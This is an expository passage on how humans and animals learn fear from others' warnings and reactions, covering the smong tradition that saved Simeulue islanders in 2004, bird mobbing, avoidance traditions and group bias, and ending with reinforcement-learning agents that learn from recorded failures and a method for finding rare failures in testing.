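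It is less clear whether being told about a danger works as well as watching someone else react to it. In *Learning via instructions about observations*, some volunteers watched films of a man who showed distress when he heard an unpleasant sound after one coloured square. Others saw only examples of his reactions and then read a description of which square went with them. The descriptions changed how people responded, but the experiments gave conflicting results on whether they worked as well as the films. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* compared people who heard how to avoid a shock with people who watched a demonstrator avoid it. Both groups extended the avoidance about equally to shapes of a similar size. However, all of them had already been through fear conditioning, so the only thing they learned from someone else was how to avoid the shock.

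Warnings in words clearly reach further than demonstrations. A demonstrator can frighten only people who watch in person or on film, but a warning can outlive everyone who saw the harm, as it did on the Indonesian island of Simeulue, and can even be used to train a computer program that learns from text. The listener only has to listen, but depends entirely on the speaker because there is no grimace or wound to see.

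Because words can easily correct an instructed fear, they can also easily mislead people about a danger. Atlas's volunteers had every reason to believe the announcements, which were true, but a false one would presumably have changed their sweating just as fast. In the laboratory, they would have discovered the lie within a few trials, when the next shock came. With a lethal danger, the first person to discover that an all-clear was false would die and be unable to warn anyone else.

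## The island of Simeulue and the 2004 tsunami

On 26 December 2004 the people of Simeulue, an Indonesian island off the west coast of Sumatra, felt a huge earthquake and ran to the hills. A tsunami followed within minutes, and nearly all of them survived. Few had ever seen a tsunami, but they had heard about a wave in 1907 from parents and grandparents, who called it *smong*, a word in the island's Devayan language that also covers the stories and the advice in them. Laboratory studies of verbal warnings use mild shocks and mostly test people within days, whereas on Simeulue a warning helped people survive a lethal danger 97 years after the event that prompted it.

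### Counting the dead

The tsunami is usually reported to have directly killed seven of Simeulue's 78,128 people, or about one in 11,000. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006), in *Smong*, took the death toll from local officials. A United Nations office counted 35 deaths, but that includes people killed by the earthquake. Of the 35, 22 died in the district around the capital, Sinabang. McAdoo and colleagues found that the tsunami had not flooded the town, so they assume that most of those 22 died in the earthquake.

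One of the seven people killed was Lasamin, a 60-year-old from Sinabang, according to *Surviving a Tsunami*, a booklet of eyewitness accounts (Yulianto, Kusmayanto and colleagues, 2009). He knew about smong and took his wife to the hills by motorcycle. After the first wave drew back, he returned for some documents, and the next wave killed him. He may have thought that the danger was over or that he had time.

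Other counts differ. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026), a field study based on interviews with 35 people, cites 44 deaths and one person missing, but notes that this total may include deaths from a second great earthquake in March 2005. McAdoo and colleagues put the deaths from the March earthquake alone at more than 100, so the totals cannot all be right. UN Indonesia gives six deaths on an island of 100,000 people. On any of these counts, the tsunami killed fewer than one islander in a thousand.

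The population figure is a bigger problem than the death count, because many of those 78,128 people were not in the wave's path. Sinabang, the largest town, stayed mostly or entirely dry. In the populous south the waves averaged 3 m, high enough to destroy whole villages but far lower than in the north. A fairer test is to look at a village that the sea destroyed. McAdoo and colleagues visited one, Langi on Simeulue, and compared it with Jantang on the Sumatran mainland.

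| | Langi, Simeulue | Jantang, mainland Aceh |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the epicentre | about 40 km | 225 km |
| Time from the end of the shaking to the first wave | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Height the water reached | 10–15 m | at least 19 m, judging by a stranded refrigerator |
| Residents | about 800 | about 10,000 |
| Deaths | none | well over half, by some reports |

The water was higher at Jantang, but people there had more than twice as long to escape. Many mistook the roar of the sea for gunfire, because soldiers and separatist rebels often fought nearby. They stayed indoors, as they had learned from experience to do during shooting, and so remained in the tsunami's path. McAdoo and colleagues interviewed only four survivors in Jantang, but none of them had known that an earthquake could bring a tsunami.

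### A rule inside a bedtime story

A smong story describes three events in order. The ground shakes, the sea draws back beyond the usual low tide, and then the water rushes inland. The storyteller often ended by telling the child to run to the hills if the first two happened. The child learned a cue that everyone on the island could feel and an action that most people could take without equipment or orders. Yulianto and colleagues report that islanders treat a strong earthquake as reason enough to run, especially at night, when they cannot see the sea. Running without waiting for the sea to draw back saves minutes. According to McAdoo and colleagues, the wave reached Langi in eight minutes, and even a system of ocean buoys would have needed at least ten to produce a warning.

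Grandparents usually told the story to grandchildren, to fill free time, teach good behaviour or put a fire or an earthquake in perspective. One man interviewed for *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* remembered hearing it from his grandmother as she rocked him to sleep in a cloth swing. The victims' graves, stones from the foundation of an old mosque and lumps of coral that the sea had left in the rice fields also served as reminders. Around the 1990s somebody marked the date 1907 in cement on some of the graves.

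The islanders also have songs about smong. In one set of verses, smong is the child's bath, the earthquake its cradle, thunder its drum and lightning its lamp. The man who compiled them said he had arranged older anonymous sayings. Rahman, Sakurai and Munadi (2017), in *Indigenous knowledge management to enhance community resilience to tsunami risk*, conclude that people preserved the knowledge mostly in oral stories between 1907 and 2004, so it is unclear how much the songs in their present form contributed to the escape.

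The verses are surprisingly soothing for a warning about a disaster that had killed a large part of the island's population. Their compiler explained that people on Simeulue must be friendly with earthquakes and waves so that they do not panic. Laboratory studies of instructed fear mostly measure whether the listener becomes afraid, but, as in Mueller's online game, fear may not predict what people do. Simeulue's children learned what to do, and how frightened they were may not have mattered much, though nobody measured this.

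Rahman and colleagues describe tsunami poems from two parts of mainland Aceh, *Ie-Beuna* around Banda Aceh and *Gloro* in Singkil. The poems only implied a warning, and people there enjoyed them as beautiful poetry without recognising any advice about disasters. A memory of harm can evidently survive in words after people stop treating it as a warning.

Even on Simeulue, not everyone believed the story. One man in the 2026 study had moved there from Nias, an island to the south that the 1907 tsunami also struck, and had heard about smong from neighbours. When the others ran to the hills in 2004, he went down to the shore to see whether the story was true. He saw a large dark wave coming, climbed a coconut tree and survived. The researchers think he doubted the story because he had not heard it from his own family. One man's experience cannot establish that, but it does show that people who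 doubt a verbal warning may test it, which is usually fatal in a tsunami.

### Hills, waves and hindsight

Simeulue had a natural advantage because its hills stand close to the coast, while many other places had broad plains and nowhere to run (Taipei Times, 2005). Yulianto and colleagues put the distance from the shore to the foot of the hills at 1 km at most, compared with up to 3 km of low ground along most of the mainland coast. Covering 1 km in 8 minutes means jogging at 7.5 km an hour. Covering 3 km in 20 minutes takes 9 km an hour, which many children and old people could not manage. Some mainland villagers would probably have died even if they had known exactly what to do.

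But many people on the mainland who had time or high ground did not use it. The earthquake knocked people off their feet, and the wave took about 45 minutes to reach central Banda Aceh, long enough to walk 3 km. Residents went outside to look at the collapsed buildings. At a quarry near a hill, the workers scattered when the ground shook and went back to work when it stopped. Other people watched the sea drain away or collected the fish it left behind. They all noticed the same cues as the people of Langi but did not know what the cues meant.

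Langi is the best evidence that the tradition worked. Its 800 or so people had to reach ground 30 m above the sea within eight minutes of the shaking, too soon to wait until they saw a wave, and all of them did. The hills made the escape possible, and the stories are the most likely reason everyone left in time.

The evidence has a serious gap because no one surveyed islanders before 2004 to find out how many knew the smong rule or intended to follow it. PreventionWeb's *How a century old local story saved thousands of lives* points out that outsiders did not know about smong then. Researchers collected the accounts from people who had just escaped a disaster and may have remembered their grandparents' advice as clearer than it was. McAdoo and colleagues saw one possible physical trace of the earlier tradition, bamboo shelter frames on a ridge. Residents said the community had built them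 for tsunami evacuations before 2004, but the researchers could not tell whether the site had also served another purpose.

Not all the survivors credit the stories for their escape. The Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, reports that many credit God and others think the earthquake lifted the land out of the sea's reach. Uplift is an unlikely explanation, because the areas that rose were among the hardest hit. The survivors had all run regardless of what they believed, and they ran again when the next great earthquake struck at night in March 2005. By then they had seen a tsunami themselves, so the second escape is weak evidence for the effect of the stories.

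A case from Papua New Guinea supports the same conclusion. In 1930 a tsunami similar in size to the 2004 one killed between 0.1% and 1% of the people on the coast there, while the 2004 tsunami killed between 10% and 90% in various places. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds oral traditions effectively warn people about tsunamis and reduce mortality* describes research that attributes the lower death rate in Papua New Guinea to stories people had heard from their elders. The comparison is rough because coasts differ in many other ways.

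### A memory that was partly wrong

Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* explains that the islanders' memory of the 1907 disaster gradually merged two earthquakes into one story of violent shaking followed by a wave. The first earthquake caused the tsunami. Martin, Li and colleagues, in *Reassessment of the 1907 Sumatra "Tsunami Earthquake"*, found that the wave was far too large for the earthquake's measured strength. In such an event, known as a tsunami earthquake, people on shore may feel only weak shaking. The later earthquake, of about magnitude 7, destroyed many houses. The death toll is also uncertain. In the legend, up to 70% of the population died, while Martin and colleagues write of hundreds of deaths on Nias and Simeulue together.

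The merged memory happened to fit the 2004 tsunami, which followed violent shaking, but it would fit some others badly. The tsunamis that killed 238 people on Java in 1994, about 700 there in 2006, and 22,000 in Japan in 1896 all followed earthquakes that people on the nearest shores barely felt. After an earthquake like these, the only warning for people on Simeulue would be the retreating sea, and they would have to see it.

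The people of Simeulue also run uphill after earthquakes that cause no tsunami. A member of the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2024) recalled that this happens every two or three years. At that rate, they would have made between 32 and 48 such trips from 1907 to 2004, almost all without a tsunami. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.3, ten harmless earthquakes would reduce the strength of the learned association between earthquakes and tsunamis from 1 to less than 0.03, and the islanders should have stopped running within a generation. When the work group member visited Langi and asked people why they kept running, they answered that every earthquake was a chance to practise.

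The islanders followed a rule of climbing to safety after an earthquake, regardless of how strongly they expected a wave. The rule made sense even if a wave followed only one earthquake in 40, because an unnecessary climb does little harm compared with drowning. False alarms would extinguish a conditioned fear, but here they gave people practice in evacuating.

### Floods that people forgot

Most communities probably do not remember disasters as well as Simeulue did. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic. They compared how high above the nearest watercourse people founded new settlements before and after each of seven extreme floods on the Vltava river between 1118 and 1845. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher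 up than before, but the next generation returned to about the old level. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory depends on living witnesses, and they call the idea of knowledge handed down from a distant past "a myth".

The data are too weak to fully support the conclusion. The rest of the country, which served as a control, showed the same rise and fall, and the rise there was larger. Fanta and colleagues reply that the great floods also hit much of that area, but that means it was not a clean control. Among the 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, the share founded inside the zones did not differ significantly overall before and after floods. Fanta and colleagues also accept that the founders may have remembered the danger and still chosen to live near water because they needed it every day.

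This last possibility helps to reconcile the case of the Czech settlers with that of the islanders. Moving a village uphill burdens its people every day, while running from an earthquake disrupts their lives for a few days every few years. Simeulue's stories had preserved the easier precaution, running, but the villagers still lived on the shore, and in 2004 they lost their houses. Fanta and colleagues think that people forget information unless they hear it repeated about once a generation, and frequent earthquakes reminded the islanders far more often than that.

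Smong's survival for 97 years is also less remarkable than it sounds, because many islanders in 2004 had learned the story from a witness, or from someone taught by one. Few if any witnesses were still alive by then, but a child of ten in 1907 could have told the story in the 1970s to grandchildren who were adults in 2004. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* cites an estimate that memories passed on in everyday conversation last 80 to 100 years. By that estimate, the 2004 tsunami came near the end of the period in which smong could be expected to work.

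Japan has carved tsunami warnings in stone to make them last longer. In the hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone from the 1930s warns people not to build below it, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of the houses, which were all above the stone. The town of Taro had relied on sea walls about ten metres high, and the same tsunami went over them. People who have learned to run uphill can keep climbing when a wave is higher than any wall built to stop it. In the same disaster, about 2,900 schoolchildren survived by running uphill at once, without waiting for teachers or parents. Their schools had taught them to do this since 2005, under a local principle called *tsunami tendenko*, so teaching this rule does not always take a century of family stories.

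On Simeulue, the disaster agency now focuses on people born after 2004, some of whom have never met a survivor. Many of them hear about smong from their families but do not quite believe it until they see videos of the 2004 tsunami on social media, whereas their grandparents had only the story.

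## False alarms, overgeneralization and group bias in socially learned fear

The people of Simeulue lose little by climbing a hill after an earthquake that brings no wave. Other false fears do more harm, and animals can pass them to one another. In the 1970s the ethologist Eberhard Curio and his colleagues in Bochum, Germany, taught captive blackbirds to attack a harmless bird. Blackbirds mob owls and other predators, calling loudly and swooping at them until they leave. The researchers placed a box between two blackbirds and arranged it so that each saw something different inside. The demonstrator saw an owl and mobbed it. The observer saw a stuffed Australian honeyeater, a bird it had never met, so it looked to the observer as if the demonstrator was mobbing the honeyeater.

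*Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978) reports that the observer blackbirds began to mob the honeyeater too, and still did so when they later saw it alone. Each observer could then teach a new bird, and the habit passed along a chain of at least six birds. In a companion paper, *The Adaptive Significance of Avian Mobbing*, Curio, Ernst and Vieth (1978) found that observers mobbed the harmless honeyeater about as strongly as they would a real predator. The same training also worked with a plastic bottle of similar size, though less well. Blackbirds therefore seem to have a weaker form of the rhesus monkeys' bias, since the monkeys learned no detectable fear of flowers.

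Wild birds can be less likely to learn false alarms. Davies and Welbergen, in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, studied reed warblers, in whose nests cuckoos lay their eggs. Warblers that saw their neighbours mob a cuckoo became more likely to mob cuckoos themselves, but seeing neighbours mob a harmless parrot did not change how they treated parrots. The warblers watched from the next territory, whereas Curio's birds watched at close range, so the difference may be due to how well the observers could see as much as to the species.

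### One startled bird or two

A flock of birds can also become frightened without learning anything. Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015) describes how news of a predator spreads through a flock, which then flees together. Most of the birds never see the predator, so they cannot tell a true alarm from a false one.

Suppose 20 birds are feeding and each has a 1% chance of startling at nothing in any given minute. The chance that none startles is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so a flock that flees as soon as one bird startles will flee for nothing in 18.2% of minutes, about 11 times an hour. Exactly one bird startles in 16.5% of minutes, so a flock that waits for a second bird will flee for nothing in only 1.7% of minutes, about once an hour.

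Waiting puts the flock at greater risk when the predator is real. Suppose each bird has a 10% chance of spotting a hawk in time. The table compares the two rules for flocks of 20 and five.

| Flock | Flees when | Flees for nothing | Fails to flee from a real hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 birds | one bird startles | 18.2% of minutes | 12% of attacks |
| 20 birds | two birds startle | 1.7% of minutes | 39% of attacks |
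| 5 birds | one bird startles | 4.9% of minutes | 59% of attacks |
| 5 birds | two birds startle | 0.1% of minutes | 92% of attacks |

If a hawk attacks the larger flock once in 1,000 minutes, waiting for a second bird saves about 165 needless flights in that time and adds 0.27 missed attacks, or one extra missed attack for roughly 610 flights saved. Because a hawk usually takes one bird, each flight saved would raise a given bird's risk of death by about 1 in 12,000 in a flock of 20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hungry the birds are and how much a minute away from food matters to them. A flock of five has few false alarms to avoid and hardly ever escapes if it waits.

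Waiting for a second bird to notice a hawk also takes time. If each bird needs ten seconds on average to notice a hawk in plain view, the first of 20 birds notices it after about half a second and the second after about one second. A hawk diving at 30 metres a second covers about 15 metres in that half-second.

These calculations assume that the birds startle independently. If the second bird jumped only because the first one did, its reaction adds no evidence of a predator, and a flock that waits for two birds to startle will flee almost as often as one that waits for a single bird. The same problem arises when people count frightened witnesses. If ten people fear a lake because one of them saw something in it, their fear should count as one observation.

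### Why nobody tries the other picture

A bird that flees from a false alarm seldom learns that it was false. Lindström and Olsson (2015), in *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning*, studied how copied avoidance can become a tradition for this reason. In their experiment, 25 volunteers first watched somebody else choose picture A over picture B every time, without seeing what followed. The volunteers then chose between the two pictures 20 times themselves, having been warned that a wrong choice could bring an electric shock. Neither picture brought a shock, but they chose A more than 95% of the time.

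Another 20 people saw the same choices but hoped to win cinema tickets rather than avoid a shock, and they chose A only about 60% of the time. None of their choices won anything, which gave them a reason to try the other picture. People who fear a shock and don't get one have a reason to keep choosing the same picture. A third group of 20 received shocks at random, whichever picture they chose, and chose A less than 70% of the time, so people give up a copied precaution when they see it fail.

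The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows why the first group stuck with A. If the warning sets V at 0.5 for both pictures and the learning rate is 0.3, three harmless choices of A lower its V to 0.35, then 0.25, then 0.17. Nobody chooses B, so its V stays at 0.5. B's V is now about three times A's, so B seems more dangerous, though the two are equally safe.

Lindström and Olsson then tested whether the habit would outlast the person who started it. Ten people watched the demonstrator who always chose A, another ten each watched the choices of one of the first ten, and so on for five generations. At the end, people still chose A 95% of the time. If each person had repeated 95% of the choices they saw and reversed the rest, the share would have fallen to about 80% by the fifth generation. People seem to have inferred a rule, "choose A", and ignored the occasional exception.

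B offered no advantage, so a sensible person with no other information would also have avoided it. A real taboo on a nourishing food is different, because everybody goes without that food every day. The experiment included no such loss, so it shows how easily people adopt a pointless precaution when it does them no harm, but it is much weaker evidence of how long they would keep a harmful one.

*Socially Dependent Avoidance Learning* (Lindström, 2014), an earlier account of the same research, extends the result to a computer-simulated society of 100 agents. Each agent watches another agent's choices and then makes its own. Agents die at random, and new ones that know nothing replace them. The agents tend to copy what they see, and they find it rewarding when a punishment they feared does not arrive. These two tendencies were enough to produce a lasting tradition of avoiding B, whether B brought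 a punishment 0.5% of the time or never.

At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that chose B 20 times in a row would have only about a 10% chance of being punished even once. Most agents therefore could not discover for themselves whether the tradition was useful. Similarly, a person on Simeulue could live a long life without seeing a tsunami, and would have had no way to tell from experience whether the story was a superstition. Somebody has to test such a belief to find out whether it is true, and the man from Nias who walked down to the shore in 2004 nearly died doing so.

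### Whose experience counts

Observers could avoid some false fears by choosing carefully whom to learn from. Selbing (2017), in *Learning From the Behaviors and Experiences of Others*, describes an experiment she published with Lindström and Olsson in 2014. Forty-two people learned to choose between pairs of abstract pictures. One picture in each pair brought a shock 20% of the time and the other 80%. Before choosing, participants sometimes saw which picture a demonstrator had picked, and sometimes also whether the demonstrator had received a shock. Half of them watched a skilled demonstrator and half watched one who chose at random, without being told which.

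When people saw only the choices, those with the skilled demonstrator did better, and they copied more as the experiment went on. When people also saw the shocks, the demonstrator's skill made no difference. This makes sense because a shock was four times as likely after a bad picture as after a good one, so seeing a single shock raised the chance that the picture was the bad one from 50% to 80%, however the demonstrator had chosen it. Someone who is bad at avoiding danger can still be a good source of information about it, as long as the observer sees what happens to them.

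People do not always use what they see happen to others. In Selbing and Olsson's *Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation*, 46 volunteers saw the choices and shocks of two demonstrators, one who performed well and one who performed at chance. The researchers told half of the volunteers that both demonstrators had done well before, and the other half that both had done badly. Those who expected poor demonstrators learned less from them, regardless of how well the demonstrators actually chose. Their pupils also widened less just before each of the demonstrators' choices, which suggests that they were paying less attention. People may therefore learn very little from seeing someone with a reputation for carelessness get hurt.

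Both experiments measured choices, not fear of a cue. According to *Watch and Learn*, no experiment on observed threat had yet directly varied the demonstrator's credibility or skill. The demonstrator's age seems to matter little. In evidence the review describes, children aged six to ten learned about equally from the frightened faces of adults and of other children.

Group membership seems to matter more. *Social learning of fear and safety* (Golkar, Castro and Olsson, 2015) reports two experiments in which people learned both fear and safety better from a demonstrator of their own race. *The interplay of social group biases in social threat learning* (Golkar and Olsson, 2017) tested whether a shared loyalty could offset this in 95 white Swedes who followed one of two rival football teams. Each watched a film of a white or a black man who received shocks when a picture of a snake appeared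 but not when a picture of a spider did. The researchers described the man as a supporter of the volunteer's own team or of its rival.

Volunteers who had watched a white supporter of their own team later sweated more at the snake than at the spider, while those who had watched a white supporter of the rival team showed no difference. The demonstrator's team made no difference when he was black. The researchers conclude that a shared team did not reduce the effect of race. But taken together, the volunteers who watched a black demonstrator did sweat more at the snake, so they learned more from him than others learned from a white rival, which does not fit a simple ranking of races. The groups had only 23 or 24 people each, and the effect appeared only in the first three showings of each picture, so the study needs repeating.

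People seem to learn about threats no better from friends than from strangers. This is unexpected if people learn more from their own group, and it differs from mice, which learn more from siblings and long-term partners. *Learning about threat from friends and strangers is equally effective* (Kaźmierowska, Szczepanik and colleagues, 2022) also reports a similar pattern of brain activity in people who watched a friend and people who watched a stranger. These results could fit with a group bias if observers discount people they see as outsiders but do not give extra weight to people they know. The strangers in the friendship study were presumably ordinary members of the volunteers' own society, and nothing marked them as rivals.

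Observers who discount what happens to outsiders miss a chance to learn about danger without being harmed themselves. A shock hurts a rival supporter as much as anyone else, and a cliff that kills a foreigner can kill a local too.

### Fear of whole groups

People can also learn to fear or dislike a group by watching others. *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (Schultner, Lindström and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,550 people, in which volunteers watched a prejudiced person interact with members of social groups. The volunteers took on the person's prejudice without noticing the bias, and presumably thought they were learning about the groups.

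First-hand evidence does not always correct such attitudes. Lindström's thesis describes four experiments in which people chose between two pictures to avoid shocks. One picture showed something people tend to think dangerous, such as a snake, a gun, an angry face or a face of another race. In half of the 70 trials, this picture was the safer choice, with a 30% chance of a shock against 70% for the other. People did worse in these trials than when the alarming picture was the more dangerous one, because they kept avoiding it. With faces of another race, this happened only in people with above-average racial bias.

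The model that best fit participants' choices used two separate values. One was learned from the shocks, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and the other was a fixed penalty on the alarming picture that harmless trials did not reduce during the experiment. Guns carried about as large a penalty as snakes, so a danger need not be ancient to produce one. The researchers also asked other people where their bad impressions of these things came from, and the answers suggested that many came from family, news and films.

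### Fear that spreads to similar things

A fear usually spreads to things that resemble its original object. Psychologists call this generalization. No two wasps look exactly alike, so a child who feared only the wasp that stung her would be badly protected. When the fear spreads to things that are clearly harmless, it is called overgeneralization.

How much caution is useful depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose that a poisonous berry does 1,000 times as much damage as a safe berry does good. A forager should refuse any berry with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being poisonous, which will include most berries that look at all like the one that killed a companion. The same caution would be excessive if the berry only caused a stomach ache. An observer who has seen a death therefore has good reason to generalize widely.

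It is less clear whether observers generalize more widely than victims do. They might, because someone watching from a distance may not notice exactly what the dangerous thing looked like. They might also generalize less, if their fear is weaker. A proper test would train one group with shocks and another with a film until both were equally afraid, then show both groups a series of cues ranging from the danger cue to the safe one. Such direct tests are scarce. The experiment on avoiding shapes of similar sizes doesn't qualify, because everyone in it had been conditioned first-hand.

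Some indirect evidence suggests that fear learned by watching others can be imprecise. *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure* describes 35 pairs of male friends in which one friend watched in person, rather than on film, as the other received shocks. Observers who knew which square had preceded the shocks later blinked harder at sudden noises while looking at either that square or the safe one. Their fear may have spread to the safe square, or they may just have been nervous because they were now sitting where their friend had been.

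Other evidence suggests that observers can distinguish real danger from a demonstrator's general anxiety. In the last study of her thesis, Selbing showed people a demonstrator who looked anxious before both of two cues, as people with anxiety disorders often do, although only one cue brought a shock. The observers learned to tell the cues apart as well as people who had watched a demonstrator who was anxious only before the dangerous one. They evidently gave more weight to the shocks than to the demonstrator's anxiety. A child whose mother tenses at every dog can't do this, because the child never sees a bite.

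How widely fear generalizes can also depend on the race of the person feared. *The Spread of Fear*, a preprint, reports that after learning to fear one face, people judged a wider range of new faces to be threatening when the faces were black. This bias was strongest in people generally sensitive to threat. Participants' bodily responses, however, depended on how similar each new face was to the original, regardless of race. The bias therefore seems to arise when people decide whether a face is the one they fear, the kind of decision that can lead a witness or police officer to identify the wrong person.

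### Rats that trust a sick companion

Animals sometimes make the opposite error and fail to learn from a real danger. A Norway rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will often refuse it for a long time afterwards. In 1983 Bennett Galef and colleagues tested whether rats also learn to avoid a food from a sick companion. They fed a rat something new, made it ill, and then let a healthy rat spend time with it. The healthy rat did not learn to avoid the food. If anything, rats in this situation later preferred it, just as they prefer foods they smell on a healthy companion.

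This failure seems strange in an animal that people have been trying to poison for centuries. Part of the explanation may be that a rat that eats deadly bait often does not come back. Most of the rats that another rat meets have survived their last meal, so the smell of a food on a companion's breath is usually good evidence that the food is safe. It misleads the observer when the food is poisonous, which is when the observer most needs a warning.

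The form of the signal may matter too. Selbing's thesis describes Garcia and Koelling's classic finding that animals connect a taste with poisoning much more readily than with a shock. Nausea seems to be the harm that makes a taste repellent. A rat beside a sick companion feels no nausea, and the illness may begin so long after the meal that the rat has nothing to link the two. Mice learn readily from a companion's shock, which is immediate and makes the companion squeal. The same kind of animal may therefore learn from others about one lethal danger but learn almost nothing from them about another.

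### Losing a fear by watching someone else

Watching others can remove a false fear as well as create one. In 2013, Golkar, Selbing and colleagues taught 49 men to fear a photograph of an angry man by following six of its nine appearances with a shock. A second photograph was never followed by a shock. The men then watched a film of both faces appearing on a screen without shocks. In one version, a calm person sat in front of the screen, connected to the same kind of equipment. The other version showed only the screen.

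The men who saw only the screen kept sweating more at the dangerous face during the film, while those who saw the calm person did not. The researchers then gave everyone three unexpected shocks, to see whether these would revive the fear, and showed them the faces again. The fear returned only in the men who had not seen the calm person.

The calm person might have helped merely by distracting the men or keeping them company. To check, the researchers showed another 19 men a film in which the person received four shocks and flinched. Fear came back more strongly in these men than in those who had watched the calm person, so the benefit evidently came from seeing that nothing bad happened to somebody else.

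Golkar, Haaker and colleagues (2016), in *Neural signals of vicarious extinction learning*, repeated this in a brain scanner with 20 men. Each man learned to fear two faces, then watched a film in which another person sat calmly through one face and received shocks after the other. The men saw both faces equally often and received no shocks themselves during the film. After the reminder shocks, they sweated less at the face that had been safe for the other person. Their responses to that face still rose slightly, so the film greatly reduced the return of fear but may not have prevented it entirely. Unlike the 2013 experiment, which included a group that saw no other person, this comparison cannot separate the benefit of watching someone calm from the harm of watching someone in pain.

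The scans showed an unexpected pattern in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region behind the forehead that helps suppress learned fear during ordinary extinction. During the film, its activity rose for the face that still signalled pain for the other person and fell for the face that had become safe. When the men faced the pictures themselves, the pattern reversed. Golkar and colleagues suggest that sharing someone else's safety reduces the need to suppress the fear. They cannot tell whether the men had lost the old memory or gained a stronger memory of safety. The men also took the final test straight after the film, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months, which therapists would need to know.

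Watching a calm demonstrator first can also immunize adults against a fear they have not yet learned, as it can monkeys. In further experiments by Golkar and Olsson, this protection persisted when the demonstrator was no longer there, but disappeared when one person had been calm and a different person later got the shocks (Karolinska Institutet, 2016).

Observers seem to learn that a thing is safe for a particular person, and to treat a second person's pain as new evidence of danger. A father who handles dogs calmly may not protect his daughter from picking up a fear of them from a nervous friend. If a dog really has bitten the friend, the daughter benefits from learning that fear.

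## Machine agents that learn from other agents' failures

A rat that meets a sick companion does not learn to avoid the food that made the companion ill, perhaps because nothing the rat senses links the food to the illness. By contrast, researchers can give a computer program complete records of another program's runs, with every position and action in order and a label on the runs that ended in catastrophe. The label serves the same purpose as a scream or a grimace, and it is only as accurate as the person or simulator that supplied it. Most of these failures happen in simulators, where a crash wastes only computing time.

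### An agent that learns only from its own falls

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied agents that learn about danger first-hand. They used a deep Q-network, an RL agent whose neural network estimates how much reward each action will bring. In one game the player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. The network soon learned to stay back from the edge. Falls then became so rare in its training data that it forgot them, went back to climbing and fell again. The researchers added a second network, a failure predictor that they call a fear model, and trained it on a permanent store of the states that had come just before a catastrophe. It estimates the probability F that a state will end in catastrophe within a few steps. At each step the agent moves its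 estimate of an action's value towards

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, the middle term is the best value the agent expects from the next state s′, and λ is the weight given to the fear (not the λ of the Rescorla–Wagner rule). The study used λ = 0.5 for the Atari games, so an 80% risk takes 0.4 off the value of a move. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. But the fear model has no examples of danger until its own agent has fallen, so a robot that learned this way would have to break before it could learn what to avoid.

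### Finding a strong agent's failures through its weak ancestors

A machine agent can learn from another agent's failures instead of its own. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used the failures of early, less capable versions of an agent to find the rare failures of the final version.

Rare failures are hard to find by ordinary testing. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that thinks one accident caused by its car would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably sure it is good enough. They met the same problem on a smaller scale with a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, the robot fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a predictor trained only on the finished robot's falls would have had almost nothing to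 learn from. But the robot had fallen much more often earlier in its training, and the researchers already had those records.

Their method has four steps:

1. During training, record how each episode began (the shape of the track or the robot's posture), which version of the agent was acting, and whether it failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting state and the version of the agent.
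3. Draw a batch of random starting states for the finished agent, score them all with the network, and keep the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Run the finished agent from that state. If it does not fail, return to step 3 with a new batch.

The method saves effort because scoring a state takes far less computing than running an episode. Suppose the finished agent fails in one episode in 10,000, and the 1% of starting states that the predictor rates as riskiest account for half the failures. Episodes that start in those states fail 50 times as often as the average episode, so a tester who uses only those states would find a failure every 200 episodes on average, instead of every 10,000.

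The same tester would get the overall failure rate wrong, because the other half of the failures are scattered through the remaining 99% of states. To measure the overall rate, Uesato and colleagues allow any starting state but favour the risky ones, then give less weight to a failure the more they favoured its starting state. This reduces the number of episodes needed by much less than the search does. In the example, the best split would start about 9% of episodes in the risky group and need about 40% fewer episodes than random testing for the same precision.

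The gains in the experiments were larger than in this example, but they followed the same pattern.

| | Simulated driving | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a failure | Hitting a wall | Falling over |
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Typical saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Episodes to measure the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
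| Episodes to measure the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding one failure are medians over five agents. The figures for measuring the failure rate are the number of episodes needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The saving for the humanoid was smaller when measured in hours, but still large. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, and the predictor took six minutes after 70 minutes of training.

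The researchers also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 versions tied because they never fell, although many of them would have fallen eventually. With the predictor, the researchers could choose a version over three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

All of this rests on the assumption that related agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues explain it with a simplified case in which the probability of failure is a product:

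f(x, agent) = g(x) × h(agent)

g(x) is how hard the starting state x is for any agent, and h is how error-prone a particular agent is. If a weak version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, it supplies examples of hard states 1,000 times as fast, so the predictor can learn g from it. The predictor may still be badly wrong about h for the finished agent. That does no harm here, because the tester only needs to know which states are riskier than others.

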